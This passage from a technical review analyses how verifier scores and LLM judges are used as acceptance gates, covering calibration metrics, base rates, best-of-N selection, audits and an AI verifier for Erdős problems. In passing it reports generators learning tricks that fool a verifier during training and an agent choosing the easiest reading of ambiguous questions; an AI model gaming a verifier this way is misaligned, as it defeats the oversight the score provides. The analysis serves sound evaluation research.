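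The self-rating had the lowest expected calibration error, 0.166 on average, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for word probability. The best model on this measure, GPT-OSS-120B, had an ECE of 0.100 and an AUROC of 0.668. Neither number settles whether a gate is safe, and the study contains a good demonstration of this. On SciEntsBank, two models were equally accurate overall:

| Self-rated confidence on SciEntsBank | GPT-OSS-120B | Llama-3.3-70B |
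|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| ECE | 0.081 | 0.117 |
| AUROC | 0.656 | 0.602 |
| Share of grades accepted at a 5% error rate | 11.5% | 19.5% |

Llama is worse on both standard measures, yet a school that tolerated a 5% error rate could automate far more of its grading with it. The mismatch is starker for word probability on RiceChem. For the large models, it had the highest AUROC of the three methods (0.644) but accepted nothing at a 10% error rate, while the self-rating accepted 3.8% with an AUROC of 0.612.

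### Overconfidence at the extremes

A judge that spreads its scores a little more can still be wrong too often at its highest scores. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, a benchmark covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each pair has one objectively correct response and one that is subtly wrong. The judge picks one and states its confidence from 0 to 100.

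Tian and colleagues object that ECE gives no special weight to the regions where people act on a score. Their alternative, the TH-Score, looks only at verdicts with confidence within a margin ε of either end of the scale, usually ten points:

$$\text{TH}=\bigl(e^{\,p-0.5}-1\bigr)\times\kappa,$$

where *p* is the accuracy of those verdicts and κ their share of the total, in per cent. (The published values are half of what this formula gives.) High confidence marks verdicts to keep, and low confidence marks verdicts to discard.

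For accuracies near one half, the formula is close to κ(*p* − 0.5). Up to a constant, that is the value of a gate to a user who loses as much from a wrong verdict as they gain from a right one. The TH-Score can therefore mislead users who lose more from a wrong verdict than they gain from a right one. The judge R1-Distill-Llama was 86% accurate on the quarter of verdicts with confidence in the outer five points of the scale, and 71% accurate on the 59% in the outer ten. The TH-Score is higher for the wider group, at 7.01 compared with 5.42. But a user who loses four times as much from an error as they gain from a correct verdict would gain overall from the narrower group and lose substantially on the wider one.

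The next table gives the results with the usual margin of ten points. The score pools both ends of the scale, but judges rarely state very low confidence, so almost all of the pooled verdicts probably have confidence above 90.

| Judge | Accuracy on all 350 pairs | Pairs at the extremes | Accuracy at the extremes | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 133 | 83% | 51% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 60% | 208 | 71% | 43% |
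| Llama-3.3-70B | 42% | 151 | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 27% | 7 | 43% | 27% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20% | 311 | 20% | 26% |

(Accuracies far below 50% on a choice between two responses suggest that the scoring also counted unusable or inconsistent answers as wrong.)

Mistral-Nemo is saturated. Its confidence is at the extremes on 89% of pairs, and it is no more accurate on those pairs than on the rest. Llama-3.3-70B's extreme confidence is informative, because those verdicts are 21 percentage points more accurate than its others. But nearly half of them are wrong, and narrowing the margin to five points leaves 77 verdicts, of which only 40 are right. GPT-4.1 is much more accurate within ten points of the extremes. Within five points it has only four verdicts, and although all four are right, the exact lower bound on accuracy from four cases is just 47%.

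One judge did much better. On 37% of the pairs, its confidence was within five points of an extreme, and it was right on all of them, compared with about 77% overall. Around 131 cases without an error put its accuracy on such pairs above 97% at one-sided 95% confidence. The tables are inconsistent about whether this judge was DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3-235B. Either way, the result shows that an ordinary stated confidence can be trustworthy at its top end on a difficult benchmark.

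Tian and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence by having one model read several others' verdicts and explanations before deciding. With Qwen3-235B as that model, accuracy rose from 77% to 86% and ECE fell from 0.118 to 0.064. But the TH-Score, the only one of the three measures that focuses on the extremes, barely changed, going from 17.5 to 17.4. The gains in accuracy and ECE are therefore not enough for an owner to expect a better gate.

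An easy benchmark can also hide overconfidence, because a judge that nearly always reports high confidence will look calibrated wherever it is nearly always right. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena et al., 2025) tested an 8-billion-parameter judge, J1-Llama-8B, on two benchmarks. On RewardBench, which has about 3,000 cases and on which judges are usually right, the judge's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.007. On 620 harder cases from JudgeBench, the ECE was 0.263 and the AUROC was 0.535, hardly better than chance.

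Radharapu and colleagues' own method trains a probe, a simple linear model that reads the judge's internal activations and predicts whether its verdict is correct. They found that verdicts with the highest probe scores were more accurate than those with the highest stated confidence, but there were fewer of them. On RewardBench, the probe's conservative scores made its ECE worse, at 0.190 for the same judge. An owner worried about false acceptances might still prefer the probe despite its worse calibration.

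### Verifiers built to decline

Some systems make the top bin selective by design. One is Theoria (Saldivar and Slivinski, 2026), which either certifies an answer or declines to. A language model with web search first solves the problem. A second step rewrites the solution as a series of small changes to a written state, each justified by a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. Separate judges then check whether each justification accounts for the whole change. An assumption introduced between two steps should therefore show up as an unjustified change.

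The system certifies an answer only if every step passes, sometimes after repairs or after it records a standard convention as an extra assumption. One filter can overrule objections it classifies as pedantic, so the system can certify an answer despite some objections.

The main test used 185 questions from a checked subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult, expert-level questions. Two language models judged whether each answer matched the answer key, which served as the ground truth. Theoria certified 105 answers (56.8% coverage), and 96 of these matched the key (91.4%, 95% interval 84.5% to 95.4%). The solver alone matched the key on 155 of the 185 questions (83.8%).

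Theoria's certificates therefore help distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. In a separate grading of the solver's original answers, 92.4% were correct among the questions Theoria certified and 72.5% among those it declined, a gap too large to be due to chance. Saldivar and Slivinski also report that declined answers were five times as likely to be wrong as certified ones, but they use a higher error rate for the declined group than the solver's original answers had. For the original answers, the ratio is between three and four.

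On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Theoria certified 34 of 65 answers, and 33 of those were correct. But the solver was right on 59 of the 65, including 26 of the 31 that Theoria declined to certify. With one error among the certified answers and five among the declined ones, chance could explain the difference.

Saldivar and Slivinski put the nine certified answers that disagreed with the key to a panel of four language-model judges, once with Theoria's answer and the key's both anonymous and once with labels showing which was Theoria's. The panel consistently favoured Theoria on two questions and the key on one, and the other six were ambiguous. The paper also reports a "favorable" precision of 105 out of 105, which counts all nine as correct, including the one where the panel favoured the key. Counting only the two clear wins gives 98 out of 105, or 93.3%, and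 adding the six ambiguous answers gives 99%.

Only the strict 91.4% can be fairly compared with the solver's 83.8%, because nobody reviewed the answer key for the declined answers in the same way. Even the strict figure is slightly uncertain, because a separate comparison in the paper lists eight certified errors, and only six of them are among the nine that went to the panel.

A much simpler verifier did as well as Theoria. When Claude Opus gave each answer a single confidence score, 97 of the 105 answers it scored highest were correct. For a GPT-based judge, the figure was 98. When told to certify answers only if it was highly confident, Opus certified 148, of which 134 (90.5%) were correct. It accepted more correct answers than Theoria but also more wrong ones (14 versus 9). On these counts, Theoria is the better gate only if the harm from accepting a wrong answer is more than 7.6 times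 the benefit of accepting a correct one, and the samples are too small to estimate that threshold precisely.

The two methods made partly different mistakes, so requiring both to accept an answer can make the top bin more accurate. When Saldivar and Slivinski accepted only answers that Theoria accepted and that were also in Opus's top 105, 74 of 77 were correct (96.1%), at a coverage of 41.6%. In another test, on 95 proofs with one planted error each, Theoria's judges rejected 90 and a single overall judge rejected 79. Most of the difference came from hidden premises. These rejection rates cover only bad proofs, so calculating top-bin accuracy from them would also require knowing what share of all proofs are bad.

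### Checks against a database

In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) use a program rather than a language model as the judge. The program picks out checkable claims in a model's answer, such as a molecular formula or a crystal's symmetry group, and compares them with reference databases and physical laws. The score is the share of checked claims that pass. The experiment used 528 prompts and four models: Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. The ground truth came directly from the databases, without running the verifier.

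Of the 958 answers with both kinds of score, 83% were correct. On these answers, the share of passed checks had an ECE of 0.093, while the models' stated confidence, which averaged 0.87, had an ECE of 0.139. Polat and colleagues conclude that the checks are the better signal for deciding when to abstain. They may be right, but the comparison uses only ECE and doesn't include the accuracy of answers that pass every check, which is needed to judge a gate at the top score.

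Other figures in the paper allow a rough estimate for individual kinds of claim. If a share *e* of claims is wrong, and the verifier flags a share *r* of the wrong ones with precision π (the share of flags that are justified), then the accuracy of unflagged claims is

$$1-\frac{e(1-r)}{1-er/\pi}.$$

| Claim | Accuracy of all claims | Wrong claims flagged | Flags that are justified | Estimated accuracy of unflagged claims |
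|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular formula | 78% | 92% | 51% | 97% |
| Formation energy | 69% | 31% | 55% | 74% |

The absence of a flag is strong evidence that a formula is correct, but it adds only about five percentage points for formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements). A pooled ECE does not show this difference, so the gate's owner should measure the top bin separately for each kind of claim the gate will handle.

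The result is weak because the program often fails to find the energy value in the text or to connect it with the right compound, so it can't flag the value if it is wrong. In an additional test, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote its formulas with special subscript characters that the program couldn't parse. Half of the formulas were wrong, and the verifier caught almost none of them. A score based only on checked claims can therefore be perfect when the verifier has skipped a false claim. A gate on such a score should also require that the verifier checked the claim the user depends on.

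### When a top bin is informative

The accuracy of the rejected outputs, *q*, explains why saturated verifiers make poor gates. The top bin's advantage over the outputs as a whole is

$$p-a=(1-\kappa)(p-q).$$

If the verifier accepts 90% of outputs, the accuracy advantage of accepted outputs over all outputs is only a tenth of the difference between accepted and rejected outputs. A top bin has to exclude a good share of outputs before it can be clearly more accurate than the full set. But excluding outputs isn't enough, as Llama-3.3-70B's 40 correct verdicts out of 77 show.

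If refusing an output has zero value, a gate helps only users whose break-even accuracy lies between *q* and *p*. It beats accepting nothing when *p* is above the break-even accuracy, and it beats accepting everything when *q* is below it. For Theoria, using the grading of the solver's answers, that range runs from 0.725 to 0.924, which covers anyone for whom a wrong answer does between about 2.6 and 12 times as much harm as a right one does good. For the untrained Qwen3-8B the range is very narrow, and for Mistral-Nemo the rejected verdicts were slightly more accurate than the accepted ones.

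Labels from the top bin alone can show that a gate is safe, but checking whether it is better than accepting everything also requires labels for a random sample of the items it rejects.

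## When the gated cases differ from the tested ones

A verifier's top-bin accuracy depends on the outputs it was tested on. It can change when the gate receives different outputs, even if the verifier stays the same. Gemma's top-bin accuracy, for example, was 0.87 on refined drafts but 0.77 on independent ones. The outputs may differ because correct ones become rarer, the mix of tasks shifts, an earlier step selects outputs by their scores, or the generator is trained on those scores.

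### When correct outputs become rarer

Suppose a verifier gives its top score to 50% of correct outputs and 1% of wrong ones. Call these rates *t* and *f*, and let π be the base rate, the share of all outputs that are correct. A share π*t* of all outputs are correct and get the top score, and a share (1 − π)*f* are wrong and get it too. Bayes' rule divides the first share by the sum of both:

$$P(\text{correct}\mid s=s_{\max})=\frac{\pi t}{\pi t+(1-\pi)f}.$$

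The table applies this to 10,000 outputs at three base rates.

| Base rate | Correct outputs with the top score | Wrong outputs with the top score | Coverage | Top-bin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,500 | 50 | 25.5% | 98% |
| 5% | 250 | 95 | 3.5% | 72% |
| 1% | 50 | 99 | 1.5% | 34% |

The verifier distinguishes right outputs from wrong ones equally well in all three rows, with the same AUROC in each. But a user who gains 1 on each right output and loses 9 on each wrong one would gain 2,050 in the first row and lose 605 in the second.

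The same rule is easier to use with odds. If *p* is top-bin accuracy,

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{t}{f}\times\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

Passing the gate multiplies the odds that an output is correct by *t*/*f*, which is 50 here. An accuracy of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, so the odds before verification must be at least 9 to 50, which means at least about 15% of outputs must be correct. For an accuracy of 0.99, at least about 66% must be correct.

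An owner can often spot a falling base rate without labelling anything, because coverage falls with it. Coverage κ equals *f* + π(*t* − *f*), so

$$\pi=\frac{\kappa-f}{t-f}.$$

If the gate used to open for a quarter of outputs and now opens for 3.45%, the base rate has dropped to about 5%. This estimate becomes unreliable when correct outputs are very rare. At a base rate of 1%, coverage is only half a percentage point above *f*, so a small error in *f* causes a large relative error in the estimated base rate.

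All of this assumes that *t* and *f* stay the same, but harder tasks can change them too. Kiyani and colleagues had one language model score another's answers to MATH, a benchmark of math problems graded by difficulty. From level 2 to level 5, the share of correct answers fell from 92% to 48%. The average score fell from 0.90 to 0.64 for correct answers, but only from 0.33 to 0.26 for wrong ones. A gate at a high score would probably pass a smaller share of the correct answers at level 5, so the formula with the old *t* would be too optimistic.

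### Averages that hide a weak group

Top-bin accuracy is an average over the kinds of task in the bin. If group *k* makes up a share *w<sub>k</sub>* of the bin and has accuracy *p<sub>k</sub>* there, the overall accuracy is the sum of *w<sub>k</sub>p<sub>k</sub>*. Suppose 90% of a coding agent's top-scoring programs are in Python, with an accuracy of 99%, and 10% are shell scripts, with an accuracy of 70%. Overall accuracy is 96.1%, above a break-even accuracy of 90%, but accepting the shell scripts loses value on average. If they grow to half of the top bin, overall accuracy drops to 84.5%, and accepting everything in the bin loses value on average.

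The overall figure guarantees little about any one group, because all the errors could be in that group:

$$p_k\ge 1-\frac{1-p}{w_k}.$$

If the top bin is 96% accurate overall, accuracy could be as low as 60% for a group that makes up a tenth of the bin, and zero for a group that makes up 4%.

Multicalibration is a stronger form of calibration that addresses this problem. As Gopalan and Hu explain, it requires the scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, as well as overall. For every score *v* and every group *C*,

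$$P(\text{correct}\mid s=v,\;x\in C)=v,$$

where *x* is the case being scored. The available data and computing power limit which groups the collection can include. Gopalan and Hu also describe a benefit beyond fairness to groups. Unlike ordinary calibration, multicalibration over a rich enough collection guarantees good predictions under many different loss functions.

A gate needs this condition only at the top score and in one direction, so top-bin accuracy must be at least *r* in every group. Checking this still takes many more cases than checking the pooled gate. With ten groups, and at most a 5% chance that any group below 90% accuracy passes, the owner needs 51 error-free cases from each group, or 510 in total, compared with 29 for the pooled gate. The check also doesn't cover groups that nobody listed.

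Making a gate stricter doesn't necessarily help the group on which the verifier is least accurate. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that abstain when their confidence is low, using five image and text datasets. Abstaining more often raised average accuracy but could widen the differences between groups, and for some groups accuracy fell. This is especially likely when a classifier relies on a misleading cue. For example, one that has learned to recognise water birds by the water behind them will be confidently wrong about a land bird beside a lake, and a high threshold won't remove that error. For a broad class of symmetric confidence distributions, Jones and colleagues prove that abstaining raises accuracy on a group if the classifier was already right about it more than half the time, and lowers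 it if less than half. When they trained classifiers to be about equally accurate on every group, abstaining helped every group.

### Early stopping on unfamiliar agents

Groups can also be different generators. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) examines a gate that saves money by ending an agent's run once its result seems certain. The runs come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks. A predictor reads the run so far and gives one score for eventual success and another for eventual failure, and the run stops when either reaches 0.95. Cao trained the predictor on nine coding agents and applied it to a tenth, repeating this until each of the ten had been held out once.

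The predictor ended 2,822 of the 4,989 runs early. Its 2,465 predictions of success were correct 94.6% of the time, close to its average confidence of 96.6%. For the agent gpt-5-mini, however, only 78.3% of 235 such predictions were correct. This agent accounted for less than a tenth of the predicted successes but 51 of the 132 false ones. For the other nine agents together, accuracy was 96.4%.

Base rates explain part of the difference, since agents that succeeded less often tended to have larger errors in predicted successes. Cao adjusted for this by multiplying the odds of each success score by the ratio of the held-out agent's odds of success to the training agents' odds, and the odds of each failure score by the inverse ratio. Because the adjustment uses the held-out agent's true results, it can be used to diagnose the problem but not to fix it in advance. It reduced the gap between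 confidence and accuracy from 0.186 to 0.142 for gpt-5-mini's predicted successes, and from 0.106 to 0.042 for predicted failures across all agents.

Every recorded run of gemini-3-pro succeeded, which is the most extreme base rate possible, so all 25 confident predictions that it would fail were wrong. The perfect record may well be a flaw in the data, and Cao excludes this agent from the tests that depend on base rates.

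To test whether the predictor transfers badly in general, Cao trained it on eight agents and applied it to the remaining two, for all 45 pairs. The two agents' adjusted gaps differed by a median of 0.018 for predicted successes and 0.039 for predicted failures, both below the 0.05 minimum Cao had set in advance for a broad problem. But two errors persisted whichever other agent was left out of training. The median gap was 0.138 for gpt-5-mini's predicted successes and 0.111 for claude-opus-4.6's predicted failures. Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.975 increased the gpt-5-mini gap from 0.113 to 0.170, so the predictor's accuracy did not rise as much as its confidence.

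The evidence is stronger for gpt-5-mini than for claude-opus-4.6, whose result rests on about 40 stopped runs and has a 95% interval of 0.051 to 0.149. Cao also picked these two errors out of 20 combinations of agent and prediction, then tested them further on the same runs, which tends to exaggerate errors that stood out by chance.

Neither error reappeared on TerminalBench, a second benchmark, but that test had little power. The predictor never reached 0.95 confidence that a gpt-5-mini run would succeed, so there was nothing to measure. It stopped 45 claude-opus-4.6 runs as failures, with a gap of 0.062 (interval −0.109 to 0.256). On SWE-bench, a score of 0.95 meant nearly the same thing for most agents, but someone adding a new agent could not know in advance whether it would be an exception.

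### Choosing the best of many candidates

Many systems use best-of-N selection, then accept the winner only if its score is high enough. Accuracy measured on single outputs will tend to overstate the accuracy of these winners.

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this. Suppose questions vary in difficulty and the candidates for a given question are independent draws. Suppose also that easier questions tend to produce higher scores, and that a candidate with a given score is at least as likely to be correct on an easier question. Then drawing more candidates can't raise the accuracy of winners with a given score, and may lower it.

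The proof depends on what it takes to win. Let *F*(*s* | θ) be the chance that a candidate scores below *s* on a question of easiness θ. A candidate that scores *s* wins only if the other *N* − 1 all score lower, which has probability

$$F(s\mid\theta)^{N-1}.$$

As *N* grows, this probability shrinks faster on easy questions, where other candidates tend to score well. Winners with score *s* therefore come increasingly from hard questions, where the same score is weaker evidence. If the best of 32 candidates scores 0.85, none of the other 31 scored higher, which suggests that the question is hard.

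With their 9-billion-parameter verifier, Zhuang and colleagues found that 92% of single answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct, compared with 78% of answers that had been selected from 32 candidates and scored in the same range. They estimated how easy each question was from the average score of the competing candidates. Answers scored between 0.8 and 0.9 were correct 75.6% of the time on the hardest third of this scale, 93.4% in the middle and 98.3% on the easiest. This fits the assumption that an answer with a given score is more likely to be correct if the question is easier, although an indirect measure of easiness can't prove it.

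These scores are just below the top of the scale, and the proof assumes that no two candidates tie. At a maximum score of 10 out of 10, ties are common, but a similar argument works. If one candidate gets the top score with probability *q*, the chance that at least one of *N* gets it is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

Extra candidates increase this chance by the largest factor where *q* is small, which is usually on hard questions.

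For example, suppose half of all questions are easy. On those, a candidate gets the top score half the time, and 98% of top-scoring candidates are correct. On the hard half, a candidate gets the top score 2% of the time, and only 40% of top-scoring candidates are correct. If the gate receives one candidate per question, its top-bin accuracy is 95.8%. If it instead receives the highest-scoring of 32 candidates, nearly half of the hard questions produce at least one top score, and top-bin accuracy drops to 79.3%.

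That can still be worthwhile. Coverage rises from 26% to 74%, and the system accepts more than twice as many correct answers. A user who gains 1 from each correct answer accepted and loses 1 from each error does better with 32 candidates, gaining an average of 0.43 per question instead of 0.24. But if each error loses the user 9, an average gain of 0.15 per question becomes a loss of 0.79.

### Training against the score

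Reinforcement fine-tuning changes the generator itself, making the language model more likely to produce outputs that earn a high reward, which is often a verifier's score. The usual objective also penalises the model for drifting from its starting point. If β is the strength of the penalty and *r* the reward, the ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each output by *e*<sup>*r*/β</sup> and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

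Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, use this solution to find out which errors in the reward do the most harm. They treat the true quality of the starting model's outputs as spread evenly from 0 to 1, and assume that the reward has the same distribution but may put outputs in the wrong order. Let *h*(*u*) be the true quality of an output with reward *u*. The trained model's average quality is then

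$$\frac{\int_0^1 h(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}.$$

The model drifts equally far from its starting point whatever the order, so the theorem compares rewards at equal drift. The weight *e*<sup>*u*/β</sup> grows exponentially with the reward, so mistakes among the highest rewards outweigh mistakes elsewhere.

With β = 0.1, the top tenth of rewards carries 63% of the weight, and the bottom half carries 0.7%. A perfect reward gives an average quality of 0.90. Reversing the order of the bottom half lowers that average by 0.002, while reversing the top half lowers it by 0.30.

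Reversing the order of the top half would not affect a gate that accepts outputs with rewards above 0.5. No output crosses the cut-off, so the gate accepts the same outputs, with the same average quality of 0.75. The reversal harms training because training keeps moving probability towards the highest rewards, which now go to outputs of middling quality. Training therefore depends on the order of outputs within the top region, while a gate only requires the right outputs to be there.

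Zhang and colleagues found evidence that strong responses are hard to rank correctly. They scored responses with rubrics and compared the resulting preferences with those of a GPT-4.1 judge. Rubrics written from the prompt alone matched the judge on 66% of pairs of weaker responses but only 40% of pairs of stronger ones, with ties counted as mistakes. Adding criteria that distinguished between very good responses raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 48% or 49%. In long training runs on health and finance questions, models trained with the original rubrics peaked early and then got worse, while those trained with the most refined rubrics maintained their performance for much longer.

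If the reward is whether an output passes the gate, the ideal solution makes every passing output for a given task more likely by the same factor, so the share of them that are correct doesn't change. But the pass rate grows by the largest factor on tasks where passing was rare, which are mostly hard ones, so overall top-bin accuracy falls much as it does with the best of 32. Real training can lower it further, because a model may learn a trick that fools the verifier and use it on every task.

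*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, separates verifiers by whether the candidates they score were produced with access to the score. Some verifiers score candidates produced without it, as when filtering a fixed set of recordings, and average accuracy is a reasonable standard for them. Others face a search for high scores, which can find even a rare kind of wrong behaviour that scores well. The survey requires verifiers in this second group, which includes both training rewards and gates on a running robot, to have "no exploitable region".

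That standard is too strict for a gate that checks each output once and sends nothing back to the generator, because misleading outputs reach it only as often as the generator happens to produce them. The standard does fit a gate on a model trained against the same score and, to some extent, one in a long refinement loop. Published accuracy figures are of little use in those cases. All the figures Wan and colleagues collected for robots came from candidates that nobody had optimised against the verifier.

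### Testing the outputs that reach the gate

The most direct remedy is to label outputs after selection, routing and training. Zhuang and colleagues compared this with the usual approach for 67 generator-verifier pairs, using the best of 16 candidates and a target error rate of 5%. Thresholds that had passed an exact test on single answers missed the target for 44 pairs. When they ran the same test on the selected answers instead, the thresholds missed it for none.

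Testing each route separately can matter as much. One of Zhuang and colleagues' systems answers directly when it is confident and reasons at length when it isn't. On a set of difficult Chinese-language questions, with conventional thresholds and a 5% error target, about 28% of the accepted answers from the reasoning route were wrong. With separate tests for each route, the system accepted no answers from the reasoning route, and its overall error rate was 4.6%.

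Zhuang and colleagues also recalibrated the scores using information about the selection step. For best-of-N, their model uses the winner's score, the average score of all the candidates and the number of candidates, so it can discount a high score on an apparently hard question. Across 184 settings with various kinds of selection and routing, confidence minus accuracy ranged from −11.7 to +20.5 percentage points before recalibration and from −2.7 to +2.1 after. On unfamiliar datasets, up to 6.1 points of overconfidence remained, which could still put a gate's accuracy below break-even if the break-even accuracy is high.

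When a generator is trained on a verifier's score, Wan and colleagues suggest checking its outputs with a panel of other verifiers not used in training. At each stage of training, the owner records what share of the outputs passed by the training verifier the panel rejects. A rising share suggests that the generator is learning to score well with the training verifier specifically. The panel costs less than human labels, but it can't reveal errors that all of its members share.

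### Random audits and a moving threshold

Tests before deployment can't detect later changes. Kiyani and colleagues' online algorithm keeps testing by sending a random sample of accepted outputs for strong verification. It also checks every output with a middling score and a random sample of those it would reject.

The acceptance threshold moves only when a check finds a wrong output. Suppose the target is to accept at most a share α of wrong outputs, the step size is η, and the output had a chance *q* of being checked. The threshold goes up by η(1 − α)/*q* if the wrong output scored above it, and down by ηα/*q* if the output scored below it. Dividing by *q* makes each checked case also count for similar cases that nobody checked.

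With α = 0.05, η = 0.01 and random audits of one in ten accepted outputs, each accepted error found in an audit raises the threshold by 0.095. A wrong output with a middling score, which is always checked, lowers it by 0.0005. These changes balance when the gate accepts one in twenty wrong outputs, which is the target. Without random audits, the errors accepted by a gate that let nearly everything through would never be found.

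The guarantee holds for any sequence of outputs, including one that changes over time or reacts to earlier decisions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong outputs that are accepted is at most α plus a margin that shrinks as wrong outputs accumulate. The margin can stay wide for a long time. With audits of one output in ten, η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.35 after 1,000 wrong outputs and 0.03 after 100,000.

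The algorithm did much better than that in experiments. With a 5% target on MATH, it accepted between 4.7% and 5.3% of wrong answers at all three difficulty levels. On the easier problems, it was nearly as accurate as checking every answer and used far fewer checks. At level 5, where scores were less decisive, it solved 60% of problems with 2 checks per problem. Checking every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8 checks. On small Sudoku puzzles, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks per puzzle. Checking every move solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks, and relying on the weak verifier alone solved 33.6%.

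But the algorithm controls the share of wrong outputs that the gate accepts (*f* in the base-rate example), while a gate's owner usually needs to control the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. In that example, the gate accepts 1% of wrong outputs at every base rate, so it always meets a 1% target for *f*. Yet the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is 2% when half of all outputs are correct, 28% when 5% are, and 66% when 1% are.

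The same gap appears at the base rates in Kiyani and colleagues' experiment. The last column below assumes the gate accepts 5% of wrong answers and, for illustration, 60% of correct ones.

| MATH difficulty | Answers that are correct | AUROC of the weak verifier | Accepted answers that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 92.2% | 0.88 | 0.7% |
| Level 3 | 82.7% | 0.84 | 1.7% |
| Level 5 | 47.9% | 0.74 | 8.3% |

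To keep the share of accepted outputs that are wrong below ε, the target has to satisfy

$$\alpha\le\frac{\pi t}{1-\pi}\times\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

In the base-rate example, where 5% of outputs are correct, α must be about 0.3% to keep errors below 10% of accepted outputs. A stricter threshold would probably also reject more correct outputs, so α would have to be even lower. The owner would also need to adjust this target as the base rate changed.

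If the gate already requires the maximum score, the threshold can't go any higher without closing the gate. If 1% of wrong outputs get the top score and the target is 0.5%, the algorithm can meet the target only by keeping the gate shut about half the time. The outputs it accepts while the gate is open are no more accurate than before. Kiyani and colleagues also point out that their guarantee is an average over all cases, so one kind of task can do much worse than the rest.

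The audits are useful even without the moving threshold. Audited outputs are a random sample of what the gate would accept, so their error rate directly estimates the error rate in the top bin. If the owner audits 5% of accepted outputs, it takes 580 accepted outputs to collect the 29 error-free labels that show at least 90% accuracy, and about 6,000 to collect the 299 that show at least 99%. If the stream changes before enough labels are collected, the owner has to audit a larger share or accept a weaker guarantee.

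## Gates in practice: mathematics, breast screening and eyewitness identification

In mathematics, breast screening and police work, people already act on a verifier's most confident verdicts, and researchers have published how those verdicts turned out. These records are less complete than those from a laboratory test, because checkers often examine only the cases that passed the gate or have already seen the verdict.

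### An AI verifier for open mathematical problems

In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in an online database. One part of Aletheia writes a solution, a second checks it in ordinary language and a third revises it, until the checker approves a solution or the attempts run out. The checker is a verifier with two scores, and mathematicians reviewed only what it approved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers at each stage.

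| Stage | Number | Share of graded solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Solutions that passed the verifier | 212 | – |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 | – |
| Graded right or wrong | 200 | 100% |
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Coverage was 30%. Top-bin accuracy was 31.5% if valid answers to the wrong question count as correct, and 6.5% if they don't. Nine of the 13 answers that met the stricter standard were already in the literature. Accuracy was 2% if only the four new answers count, and two of those solved only part of a problem.

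Mathematicians reviewed the solutions that passed the gate, which was too unreliable for accepting proofs unread. The team could not have reviewed outputs for all 700 problems. They graded about 15 solutions for each correct answer to the intended question, so the gate was worth using if one such answer is worth more than the work of 15 reviews.

The 50 valid but irrelevant solutions came mostly from unclear problem statements. Aletheia didn't have the database's list of conventions, so it often gave a technical term a legitimate meaning that Erdős hadn't intended. In one case the database had copied the problem accurately from a paper by Erdős, but his wording was flawed. A verifier that compares a proof with the problem as written will pass such solutions, much as RubricRefine's verifier approved code that matched false documentation. Even when a computer checks the proof, an expert still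 has to judge whether the formal statement means what the author intended.

Unclear wording is only one cause. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a question is ambiguous, Aletheia tends to choose the reading that is easiest to answer, even if an expert would see at once that nobody meant it.

The human grades are uncertain too. Most of the initial graders weren't specialists in the relevant areas, and they worked quickly to cut the pool to 27 candidates for the domain experts, so they may have discarded some good solutions. For problem 1051, one of the best-known results, four mathematicians accepted the original output and a fifth rejected it because a key step lacked rigour, and they still disagreed after debating it.

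The study could not measure how many correct solutions the verifier rejected, because no solution passed for 488 problems and nobody graded the failed attempts. How much better the verifier did than a random choice of 212 attempts is therefore unknown. If it rejected no correct solutions, it raised the share of correct answers from 1.9% to 6.1%.

Grading a random sample of the failed attempts would help, but it would be laborious. Assuming one saved draft per problem, mathematicians would have to grade about 100 drafts and find them all wrong to rule out, at 95% confidence, that the verifier rejected as many correct answers as it passed.

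### The same verifier on other problems

Aletheia's verifier did much better on easier problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* reports that Aletheia returned solutions to 29 of 30 olympiad-style problems with an accuracy of 96%. The 96% looks like an average mark, since the score over all 30 problems was 93%. On a set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those were correct. Both runs used a stronger base model than the Erdős study did, so the easier problems don't account for all of the difference.

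In February 2026, the team tried two newer versions on FirstProof, a set of ten problems from the unpublished research of professional mathematicians. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) reports that both versions returned solutions to the same six problems and nothing for the other four. Most of the experts consulted accepted four of the six solutions from one version and five from the other.

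The reported result was six problems solved out of six attempted, but this counts only the better of two solutions to each problem, which the team chose using its own mathematical expertise. Of the 12 solutions that passed the gate, 9 were acceptable. A final check by another Gemini model removed an attempt at a seventh problem but none of the three unacceptable solutions. It marked two of them correct, including one based on a misreading of the question, and had the third repaired before release, but the fatal flaw remained.

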